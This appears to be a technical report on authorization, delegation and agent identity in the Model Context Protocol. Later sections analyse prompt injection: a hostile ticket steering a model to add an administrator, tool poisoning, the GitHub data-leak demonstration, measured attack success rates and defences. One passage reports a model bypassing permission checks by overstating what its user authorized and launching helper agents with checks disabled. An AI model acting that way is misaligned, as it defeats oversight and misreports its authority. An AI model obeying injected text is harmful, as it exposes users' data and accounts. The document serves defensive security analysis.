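Large vendors moved quickly to support the new revision. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on the day the revision was released that support was rolling out across Claude products. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms, tool vendors and maintainers of MCP software kits announced support within days. But that article is mainly about the removal of sessions, which a company can adopt without changing how its users sign in.

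Dissanayaka calls metadata documents the "now-common answer" for clients and servers with no prior relationship, but gives no numbers. None of these sources counts how many authorization servers accept metadata documents, how many send their issuer, or how many have stopped allowing open registration. Researchers could estimate the first two from the descriptions that authorization servers publish, but only roughly, because those descriptions can be wrong. In the Fudan survey, 50 servers advertised a registration address that didn't work.

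*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (September 2026) found that none of the servers hosted by Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts one shared sign-in system in front of every server it hosts, so individual developers don't have to build their own. The comparison group seems to have been small, since the study describes seven open servers hosted elsewhere, which would make about 20 in total. The evidence is also indirect, because the study measured whether servers required a sign-in, not whether the sign-in followed the July rules. Still, it fits the evidence from open servers that defaults matter more than advice. A hosting platform that adopted metadata documents and strict PKCE could improve many servers at once, though a flaw in its shared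 sign-in would affect just as many.

Open registration will probably take years to disappear. Deprecation doesn't switch it off, and an authorization server that accepts metadata documents but still allows open registration remains exposed to impostors who register that way. Closing it can also shut out legitimate users. In *MCP OAuth*, a feature request written while the November 2025 revision was still the latest, a user of the code editor Cursor asks when it will support metadata documents, as VS Code and Claude Desktop already did. The user explains that without this support, Cursor can't connect to servers that require a sign-in but don't offer open registration.

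## When a server acts for a user at another service

The engineer's assistant now has a token for the issue tracker, but the tickets are in a separate database, so the tracker has to make a second call with a second credential. Many servers work this way, including 81 of the 119 whose sign-in Zhou and colleagues tested.

Suppose the tracker gains a fifth tool, which proposes a code change at a code host run by another company. This second hop, from the tracker to the code host, reaches a service with its own accounts and authorization server.

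### Whom the upstream service can identify

If the tracker uses its own account at the ticket database, the database can't distinguish between the tracker's callers, and its log attributes every change to the tracker. Unless the tracker logs its callers, nobody can find out later who deleted a project.

At the code host, the tracker would more likely act under each user's own account. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, by Descope, which sells identity software, explains how a server gets this access. When a tool has no credential for the upstream service, the server returns a link to the upstream sign-in page. The user signs in there and approves the server, and the client then repeats the original call. The server must create its own state value for this sign-in, store it with the verified user's record and check it when the user returns. The previous revision supplied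 an identifier that developers could reuse for this purpose, so code that relied on it now needs a replacement.

The code host can then apply the engineer's own rights. But the tracker uses the same client ID at the code host for every AI client that calls it, so the code host still can't tell those clients apart.

| Credential the tracker uses upstream | Whom the upstream service can identify | Whose rights limit the call |
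|---|---|---|
| The tracker's own account | The tracker | The tracker's |
| A token the user granted to the tracker | The user and the tracker | The user's, within that grant |
| An exchanged token with separate fields for user and actor | The user and the tracker | The user's, within the token's scopes |
| The client's own token, forwarded (forbidden) | The user and perhaps the client, but not the tracker | The user's, within the client's grant |

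Servers may soon hold more upstream credentials. The July 2026 revision deprecates a feature that let a server use the client's access to a language model. Descope points out that servers that need a model will have to store their own credentials for a model provider.

A *token vault* can protect such credentials by storing them in a separate service and giving callers only a reference. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the vault either makes the upstream call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. They say an attacker who steals what the caller holds gets nothing usable. This is too optimistic if the attacker controls the tracker, because the vault will keep accepting the tracker's requests until somebody revokes its access.

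### When consent to a server is taken as consent to its clients

Signing in upstream for many clients creates a confused-deputy problem of its own. The security guidance from Model Context Protocol describes a failure that requires four conditions:

1. The server uses one fixed client ID at the upstream authorization server for all its AI clients.
2. The server lets AI clients register with it through open dynamic registration.
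3. The upstream authorization server remembers the user's first approval in a browser cookie.
4. The server does not ask the user to approve each AI client before it starts the upstream sign-in.

The first three have ordinary explanations, and only the fourth is an omission. The upstream service may not offer open registration, so the server's developer registers once and gets one ID. Open registration on the server itself lets it work with assistants its developer has never heard of. Remembering an approval saves the user from repeating it.

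The code host asked the engineer whether the tracker could use the engineer's account, and the engineer agreed. The mistake is to treat this as consent to every client behind the shared server, because a client the engineer never approved could then get access in the engineer's name. Like Hardy's compiler, the tracker has real authority but doesn't keep track of who it may use that authority for.

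The remedy is separate consent for each client. The server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the upstream service. For a new client, the server must show its own consent page with the client's name, the upstream permissions it is requesting and the return address. The stored approval must identify the client, because otherwise approval for one client could be applied to another. The server must not record an approval before the user has given it.

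This shows the user one extra page for each new client and relies on them to notice any problem there, although an openly registered client can display any name on that page. A server that switches to client metadata documents should keep the extra page, since a document identifies a client but doesn't show that the user has approved it. Zhou and colleagues did not include missing per-client consent among their nine types of flaw, so their survey gives no estimate of how common it is.

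### Why a server must not forward the client's token

A developer might try to avoid the second sign-in by forwarding the token the client sent. In *token passthrough*, a server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then sends the same token to the upstream service. This is tempting because it identifies the user to the upstream service and leaves the developer with less to build.

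If a server forwards the client's token to an upstream service, the token has to be valid there, so the client can also use it there directly. Suppose a tracker lets only project owners delete projects, limits how many they can delete in an hour and logs each deletion. If the assistant's token also works at the ticket database behind the tracker, a program with that token can bypass all three controls by calling the database directly.

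The Model Context Protocol guidance adds that passthrough makes incidents harder to investigate. The tracker may be unable to read a token meant for another service, in which case it can't tell its clients apart. The upstream logs may show calls as coming from someone other than the tracker. A stolen token also causes more damage if several services accept it.

The rules therefore require servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them, and separately forbid them to forward the tokens they accept. Under the first rule, the tracker should reject a token issued only for the ticket database. But a token that names both the tracker and the database as audiences would pass the check at each, so the ban on forwarding is needed to cover that case.

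### How an audience check separates two servers

Suppose the assistant also uses the company's calendar server, which trusts the same authorization server as the tracker does. Each server rejects any token whose audience is not itself, so a token issued for the calendar won't work at the tracker, or vice versa. This check doesn't require either server to have any information about the other.

This works only if the authorization server writes the audience into the token. The current Model Context Protocol text says that tokens are bound to their audience "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must name the intended server in every request anyway, so that they are ready when support arrives. There are four possible combinations:

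| Does the authorization server bind the token to one server? | Does the tracker insist on its own name in the token? | A calendar token at the tracker | A tracker token at the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refused | Accepted |
| Yes | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| No | No | Accepted | Accepted |

In the third row, the tracker is safe but unusable, because it refuses even the tokens that the engineer obtained for it. Its operator will be tempted to turn off the check, which leads to the fourth row. Both servers then work normally, so nobody is likely to notice that their tokens are interchangeable.

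The rules allow one alternative, in which a server may "otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient, but they don't specify how. The company could run a separate authorization server for the tracker, so that calendar tokens come from an issuer the tracker doesn't accept. It could instead give each server its own scopes, which takes less work but gives weaker protection, because a token with scopes for both servers would still work at both.

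An audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen tracker token at the tracker. To prevent this, *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends methods that tie a token to a key held by its rightful user. In September, NIST (2026) also published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

### Token exchange

The tracker needs a token that works at the ticket database, carries the engineer's rights and identifies the tracker as the caller. It can get one through *token exchange*, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 8693. Otsuka and colleagues describe the exchange with an AI agent as the caller, but a tool server can use it the same way.

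The tracker sends the authorization server its own credential and the token it received from the engineer's assistant. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token for the database. The new token's *subject* field identifies the engineer, and its *actor* field identifies the tracker. The database can then apply the engineer's rights and record that the tracker made the call on the engineer's behalf. If the new token named only the engineer, the tracker would be impersonating the engineer, and the log would not show that a program was involved.

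The exchanged token proves that the authorization server accepted the engineer's token and allowed the tracker to act on it, but not that the engineer wanted this particular call. The database has to trust the authorization server completely, since that server could issue a token in anyone's name. It also has to trust the tracker to some extent, because a compromised tracker could exchange every user token it receives. The attacker would still get only the rights of people who had recently used the tracker, far less than a stored administrator account would provide.

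The subject and actor fields identify only two of the parties, though. The engineer's assistant appears in neither, so the database can't determine which AI client started the call unless the authorization server adds that information.

### Delegation signed by the user

With token exchange, other services have to rely on the authorization server's statement of what the user delegated. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation as well. The paper was published before MCP had authorization rules. Its proposal builds on OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard based on OAuth, in which an *OpenID provider* signs users in and confirms their identity to other services.

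The user signs in to the provider, registers the agent there and then issues it a delegation. The result is three linked tokens:

| Token | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Issued by the OpenID provider | Who the user is |
| Agent-ID token | Issued for the registered agent, whose owner controls its keys | Which agent is calling, and optionally what it can and can't do |
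| Delegation token | Signed by the user | That this user authorized this agent, for what purpose and until when |

The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent without breaking the link. A service that trusts the provider can then check that the caller is an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that the person gave it the permissions it is using.

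South and colleagues also want services to learn about an agent's limitations. In their example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal and produces a diagnosis even though it can't watch a specialist's video assessment. If the agent's credentials had included this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. But the agent's maker or owner would normally supply such a description, and a signature shows only that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

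The scheme requires trust in the OpenID provider and in whatever device or service keeps the user's signing key. Ordinary web sign-in doesn't require users to have such a key, so somebody would have to issue, protect and replace one for each person. Services would also have to add support for the new tokens.

The proposal leaves a gap over several hops, similar to the one in token exchange. The delegation token names a user and an agent, but not the tracker that the agent calls or the database behind it, so the tracker would need a further delegation. If the request crosses between organizations, both must trust the same provider or agree on another source of credentials. South and colleagues suggest *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that an agent can carry between services and reveal only in part. Partial disclosure would help privacy, but they acknowledge that OpenID Connect has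 better-tested support for revoking tokens and restricting them to one audience.

### Access granted by an employer

Companies often want to decide centrally which AI clients their employees can connect to which servers. Under MCP's usual rules, each employee approves each client at each server. To cancel a client's access for everyone, an administrator may have to find and revoke hundreds of separate approvals.

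Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves this decision to the employer's *identity provider*, the service through which employees already sign in to company software. Suppose the code host also runs its own MCP server and the engineer's assistant needs to use it. According to Descope, the process has four steps:

1. The engineer signs in to the assistant through the employer's identity provider.
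2. The assistant asks the identity provider, rather than the engineer, for access to the code host's server.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy and, if it allows the connection, issues a signed statement about the engineer.
4. The code host's authorization server verifies the statement and issues its own access token.

The signed statement, called an *identity assertion grant*, proves to the code host that the employer's identity provider recognizes the engineer and permits this connection. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the employer can also map its own permissions to the other company's scopes.

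According to the Agentic AI Foundation, access can change automatically when an employee joins, changes departments or leaves, because it depends on the employee's existing roles and groups. A departing employee might still keep access until the tokens the code host has already issued expire, unless the code host revokes them first.

Everyone involved has to trust the employer's identity provider and its administrators. Since employees no longer see a consent page for approved connections, a mistaken policy can give a harmful client access to every employee's account at once. An administrator who knows the company's software is probably still a better judge than an employee in a hurry. According to the extension's documentation, individual consent is the better model for consumers, who have no employer to decide for them.

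Descope notes that the extension doesn't change how tokens are checked afterwards, because the resource's authorization server still issues its own tokens. This makes the extension easy to adopt, but it also means the extension governs only the first hop, from the client to the MCP server. If the code host's MCP server uses one shared account for everything behind it, the employer's central policy doesn't separate one employee's calls from another's beyond that server.

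The extension is also new. *EMA Readiness*, an article on how to test support for it, dates the extension's stable release to 18 June 2026. At launch, it worked with one identity provider (Okta), two clients (Claude and VS Code) and seven servers, including those of Asana, Atlassian and Figma. An interest group at Model Context Protocol points out that the extension is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all work together, and it collects reports of combinations that fail. The OpenID Foundation has included the extension in its own tests of MCP products.

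### Longer chains

An agent may delegate part of its work to another agent, which calls the tracker, which calls the code host. Permissions should never grow along the way. If S₀ is what the engineer granted and S₁, S₂ and so on are the permissions at each later hop, then:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

Otsuka and colleagues call this *scope attenuation* and find no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace its authority back to a person. They give two reasons. No widely used token format carries a chain that each service can verify for itself, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing scopes. The tracker might have a scope called "edit tickets" while the code host has one called "write". A computer can't tell from the names alone whether the second allows more than the first, so someone has to define how they correspond.

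Delegation is harder between organizations because the code host may have no reason to trust the company's authorization server and no way to confirm that the earlier delegations were valid. Employer-managed access solves part of the problem by establishing trust in advance between an identity provider and another company's authorization server, but that trust doesn't extend to the services the other company calls next.

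Many services don't use OAuth. On an internet standards mailing list, Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use API keys, cookies or custom session tokens. If the ticket database accepts only an API key, for example, the tracker can't pass it a token that names the engineer. The tracker would have to check the engineer's rights itself and keep a record linking each database call to the request that caused it.

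Such records could at least help investigators after something goes wrong. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, to hold a session on tracing what agents do across services. The IETF declined the request in July 2026, but a session on the subject took place at its November meeting. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole path from a user's intention to the final action, including delegations that change along the way.

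Kotz explains in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. This will be harder than recording names. A log can show that the tracker used the engineer's token to propose a code change, but it would also need to include the original request or a separate approval to show that the engineer wanted the change.

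### Whether agents need identities of their own

The schemes above differ on whether the agent should have an identity. Token exchange can work with the identities of the user and the program, but South and colleagues give each agent its own token.

Tabata argues that MCP authorization needs no fundamentally new model of identity, only the consistent use of established OAuth practice. Otsuka and colleagues largely disagree, arguing that identity systems designed for people cannot be extended to agents, because agents can be copied, can change their configuration and may act differently when given the same input.

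Otsuka and colleagues' own survey weakens this argument. It rates *workload identity* as ready for production and reports that the payments company Block already uses it with OAuth. Workload identity gives each running program a short-lived credential after checking what the program is, so separate copies of an agent can have separate credentials without an entirely new system. Otsuka and colleagues are right that a credential can't guarantee what an agent will do next, but a new kind of identity wouldn't guarantee that either.

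A narrower case for agent identities is more convincing. An assistant's client ID doesn't distinguish between the agents running in it. Suppose the engineer has two agents in the same assistant, one that answers questions and one that sorts new tickets overnight. Both have the same user and the same client ID. If the overnight agent starts closing the wrong tickets, the tracker's operator can block it without blocking the other only if it has its own identity. An agent that works for no particular user needs one even more.

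For the summary of ticket 412, however, a separate identity would add little. The tracker can already identify the engineer and the assistant, and it needs information about what the engineer has allowed the assistant to do. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service may not need to identify an agent. It can often check that the agent has authority for an action without identifying the agent or even whoever gave it that authority.

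Flanagan considers liability the most compelling reason to identify agents, since someone has to bear the cost if an agent exceeds its instructions. But she warns that persistent identifiers could let services combine records of a person's activities. An agent looking for a flight might reveal more than a list of visited airline websites would, such as its user's medical condition and plans for a job interview. Giving an agent different identifiers at different services would reduce this risk but make chains harder to trace.

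*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent that has its own identity against the same organizational record that governs people who act for the organization, so agents wouldn't need a separate system of permissions. Before each transaction, the system would confirm that the agent's authority is still current, count the transaction against the agent's limits and issue a single-use credential. Keeping this count would catch an agent that stays within its limit on each purchase but exceeds its total budget.

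Few organizations seem to give agents their own identities so far. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, an organization can't reliably tell even its own agents apart.

### The US standards agency's work

NIST has taken up the question through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. They asked, among other things, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and whether its identity should last only as long as its task. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth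 and a framework for workload identity. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports more than 600 formal responses.

NIST's August blog post, which draws on those responses, favours giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also says that existing standards can already handle many uses of agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) similarly favours distinct identities for agents while keeping companies' existing systems. This middle position fits the evidence better than either Tabata's or Otsuka's, because most of the gaps are in connecting existing credentials across hops.

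Some readers disagreed in the comments under NIST's post. One, from the company Hushmesh, argued that every organization in a chain has to trust the infrastructure and staff of the others, that these dependencies accumulate, and that agents need a new foundation that makes the dependencies verifiable. The concern is reasonable for chains across several companies, but much less so for one company's assistant and issue tracker.

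A second NIST post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and lists the project as still soliciting feedback. The eventual practice guide should help companies manage their own agents. The February paper leaves outside agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, so the first guide may not help the code host decide whether to accept calls from a stranger's agent.

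## When a manipulated model makes the call

A tool call can pass every identity check even if no authorized person wanted it. Suppose an engineer has signed in, the assistant has connected to the real issue tracker, and the token is current and names that server as its audience. The model still chooses which tool to call, and it may be following instructions in text written by a stranger. Nothing in the request shows whether the engineer asked for the call.

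### From a hostile ticket to an administrator account

Suppose customers can file tickets, and one customer included text in ticket 412 aimed at any AI model that might read it. When the engineer asks for the summary, the client sends a call to read the ticket. The tracker checks the token and returns the ticket, including the hostile text. So far, the assistant and the tracker have both worked correctly.

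The model now has the engineer's request and the stranger's text in its *context*, the material it uses to produce its next output. No marker reliably separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, it requests a call to the tool that adds administrators, naming the stranger's account as the one to add. The client attaches the engineer's token, as it does to every call.

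Two checks could still stop this. The engineer allowed the assistant only to read and comment, so the tracker should refuse the call because the assistant lacks the required scope. If the engineer had approved wider access on the consent screen, the tracker could still refuse the call after looking up the engineer's own rights, which don't include adding administrators. But if the tracker skipped that lookup and used its stored administrator account, the stranger would become an administrator, and the tracker's log would attribute the change to the engineer.

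It is harder to stop the model from deleting the project. The engineer owns the project, so checking the engineer's rights would not block the deletion. If the grant also covers deletion, the only reason to refuse is that the task doesn't require it, and the tracker normally has no information about the task. Checking the engineer's rights limits the damage to what the engineer could have done, which for a project owner is still a lot.

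A manipulated model is a confused deputy, much like the compiler Hardy described. Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy, but they help an assistant only if it holds few of them, because a manipulated model can misuse any capability the engineer has already given it.

### Three sources of manipulation

Hostile text can reach the model through a tool's output, a tool's description, or another server the user has connected.

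| Source | Who may have written the text | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Content that a tool returns | Anyone who can write a ticket, email or web page | Whether the call serves the user's request |
| A tool's own description | The server's operator, or someone who has taken over the server | Whether anyone has reviewed this description, and whether it concerns only its own tool |
| Another connected server | That server's operator, or anyone whose text it returns | Whether material from one server may lead to calls at another |

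With returned content, the server may be entirely honest. Verifying its publisher doesn't help, because the tracker is supposed to return what customers write.

Tool descriptions are meant to guide the model, so a filter can't reject one merely because it contains instructions. The model also reads descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a hostile description can affect a task even if the tool it describes is never called.

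Researchers disclosed this weakness in MCP applications in April 2025. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) summarizes later tests, including the MCPTox benchmark, which used 45 real MCP servers and 20 AI agents. The highest attack success rate in the benchmark was 72.8%, which is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against a typical agent. Another team reached 84.2% with attacks in which the agent never called the altered tool.

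*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a browser variant, in which web pages offer tools to an agent. Manipulated tool names and descriptions led three models to make the attacker's call in an average of 59% of tests, ranging from 38% to 78% by model. The agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks, so a completed task does not rule out a successful attack.

The third source is the hardest for a server to detect. Suppose the engineer has also connected the calendar server, and text in a calendar entry leads the model to delete a project in the tracker. The tracker receives a valid call but not the calendar entry that prompted it. Data can also flow the other way, for example if the model copies a confidential ticket into a meeting invitation. Audience checks don't prevent either problem, because the client uses the right token at each server. Only the host handles traffic for both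 servers, so it has to enforce any rule about what may pass between them.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security company manipulated an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server through content the server returned. The team set up an account with several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone can file an issue. It then filed an issue there containing hostile text.

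The team, acting as the account's owner, asked Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop to look at the public repository's open issues. The model read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing it. The second description is more accurate, because the server was genuine and gave the account's owner access to the owner's own data. The team attacked its own demonstration account and gives no success rate, so the case shows that such a leak was possible but not how often the attack would work.

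Narrower permissions would have prevented the leak. The request needed only read access to the issues in one public repository. With a credential limited to that repository, the model would have had no private data to leak. A read-only credential for all the repositories would have kept the model from publishing anything through GitHub, though it might still have sent the data out through another connected tool.

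In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the data from leaking. But some useful tasks need all three, such as when a developer wants an assistant to read public bug reports, fix the private code they concern and post a reply.

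Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce the limit. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Invariant Labs doesn't measure how much of that work would be blocked.

GitHub (2025) later added a filter that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The filter probably wouldn't have caught the data in the demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because these aren't credentials.

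### How much MCP itself adds

A model can follow hostile text in any system that connects it to tools. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much MCP adds to the problem. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two existing test collections, wrote another 137, and ran them with five MCP servers and three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). As a baseline, they connected equivalent tools through direct function calls and matched the attacks, prompting and network delays.

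| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in data that a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Hostile requests to the client's model | Not applicable | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

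According to the abstract, MCP increases attack success by 23–41%. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest difference, 16.6. No single weighting of the rows for each attack type produces both overall figures, though the mismatch is less than one point. The paper also reports a smaller increase of 7–15 points when comparing its results with the published scores of the collections it adapted.

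The experiment supports the finding that the paper's MCP setup was easier to attack better than it supports the paper's broader conclusion that the weakness lies in MCP's architecture. A model reads tool results as text whether they arrive through MCP or a direct call, and an application that calls several tools directly also mixes their results in one context. The paper doesn't isolate which feature of the MCP setup made the models more compliant. It may have been how the test client presented results to the model, which another client could do differently.

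The paper's claim about trust spreading between servers is better supported. In the tests, an attacker controlled one server and the user had connected up to four others. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. This rise is plausible for any protocol, since each added server gives a manipulated model more tools and data. A user can reduce the risk by disconnecting servers that the current task doesn't need.

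Their complaint about missing *attestation* is that, in the 2024 specification they studied, a server declared which protocol features it would use, and the client had no outside authority to check this with. A server that had declared only read-only data could later try to use another feature. The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake in which servers made these declarations, but removing it doesn't provide an outside check.

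Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, in which an authority signs a certificate listing the features each server may use. Servers also sign their messages, and the extension restricts the flow of data between them. In their tests it cut overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. Certificates would help against a server that oversteps its declared role, but not against ticket 412, because the tracker is honest and would have a valid certificate. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that no protocol can solve hostile text in content that a server legitimately retrieves. It is therefore odd that the success rate of these attacks fell from 47.8% to 18.4% under the extension, and the paper doesn't explain which part was responsible.

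Attacks had the highest success rate with *sampling*, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. The server could label its own text as coming from the user, and none of the three AI applications in the study showed users the difference. The Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling in July 2026. According to the release post, new software shouldn't adopt it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months. Clients that still support it should show users which server sent each request.

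### Success rates on late-2026 models

Model developers now train their models to resist prompt injection, so attack success rates from 2024 models are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, which selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, and 0.0% of the time in the scenarios about tool use. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most models.

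These are fixed attacks, though, and a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, and reports several tests with attackers that improved through practice:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
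| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger version, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer, 14 scenarios | Automated, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

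The stronger coding attacker had trained on the scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker usually can't do, so Anthropic reasonably treats the result as a stress test rather than a forecast. It still shows that a low success rate for known attacks doesn't rule out a high one for a determined attacker.

In that test, before Anthropic added its filters, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards pass it some requests that look related to cyberattacks, and it answers them in place of Fable 5.1. The model choosing a tool call may therefore not be the one a company selected and tested. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8, because the safeguards sorted the requests and the two groups may differ.

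OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI generated the attacks with an automated system and uses the same approach to train its models, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

Even a very low failure rate can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

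1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, so the true figure could be much lower. But a stranger who can file tickets can file many, and one email can reach thousands of assistants.

People also keep finding attacks that work. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where a successful attack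 could do irreversible damage.

### User confirmation

A host can ask the engineer to approve a call before sending it. An engineer who asked for a summary would easily notice a request to add an administrator. But if the hostile text changes a call the engineer expects, such as the comment on ticket 412, the engineer has to read the whole comment to notice a copied password in it. The host should build the approval prompt from the actual call, since a manipulated model might describe the call misleadingly.

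Maloyan and Namiot measured several rules for material passing between servers, including one that asks the user each time:

| Rule | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Written instruction telling the model to get the user's confirmation | 47.2% | Not reported |
| User confirms each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

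Confirmation roughly halved the attack success rate but reduced task completion by 6.8 percentage points. That is worthwhile if people read the prompts. The authors assumed that they do, but warn that users tired of alerts may click "Allow" out of habit. They didn't test this with real users. Invariant Labs says that many people already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what their agents do, but gives no figures.

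If users approved half of the prompts without reading them, and the attacks behind those prompts succeeded as often as they do without a restriction, then by a rough calculation about 46% of attacks would succeed overall. That is hardly better than the written instruction, which doesn't interrupt anyone.

The engineer would probably pay more attention to each approval prompt if there were fewer of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. In the tracker, adding an administrator or deleting a project would require approval, but reading a ticket would not. The engineer would seldom see a prompt, so one that appeared during a summary would stand out.

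The host must also enforce confirmation where the model can't bypass it, because a model can make an unauthorized call even when nobody has manipulated it. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of the model behind Fable 5.1 bypassing broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases, together with those of bypassing safety filters, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

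### Filters

Filters can act on what the model reads or on what it tries to do, and Anthropic uses both kinds. One inspects tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The combination, called auto mode, is now the default way Anthropic's coding assistant handles permissions.

Filters have been measured more than the other defences, with mixed results. Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter on tool results cut successful attempts by more than three quarters. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the filter. Such a filter helps most when an attacker gets few tries or when someone investigates failed attempts.

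With both filters on, no attack succeeded in the 110 browsing scenarios. Those attacks were developed against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would stop an attacker who had practised on them. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat the two filters independently. The filters do work at different points, but a call that looks like ordinary work could still get past the second. For example, posting a comment on a ticket looks harmless unless the filter detects that the text is confidential.

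These results measure how many attacks filters stop, but not how often filters block legitimate work. A company would need to measure that before relying on the filters.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A host can also fix the list of allowed actions before the model reads anything from outside. For the engineer's request, it would allow one call to read ticket 412 and one to comment on it. If the model then tried to delete the project, the host would block the call, whatever the ticket contained.

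Another version divides the work between two models. One reads the ticket but has no tools, and the other can call tools but never sees the ticket. The first writes the summary, and ordinary software puts it into the comment without showing it to the second model. The stranger can still make the summary false or offensive, but can't choose which tool runs or which ticket it affects.

The main argument for these designs is that, if the host enforces the separation correctly, protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes a new attack. But the host still has to derive the permitted actions from the engineer's request, which is difficult when the request is vague.

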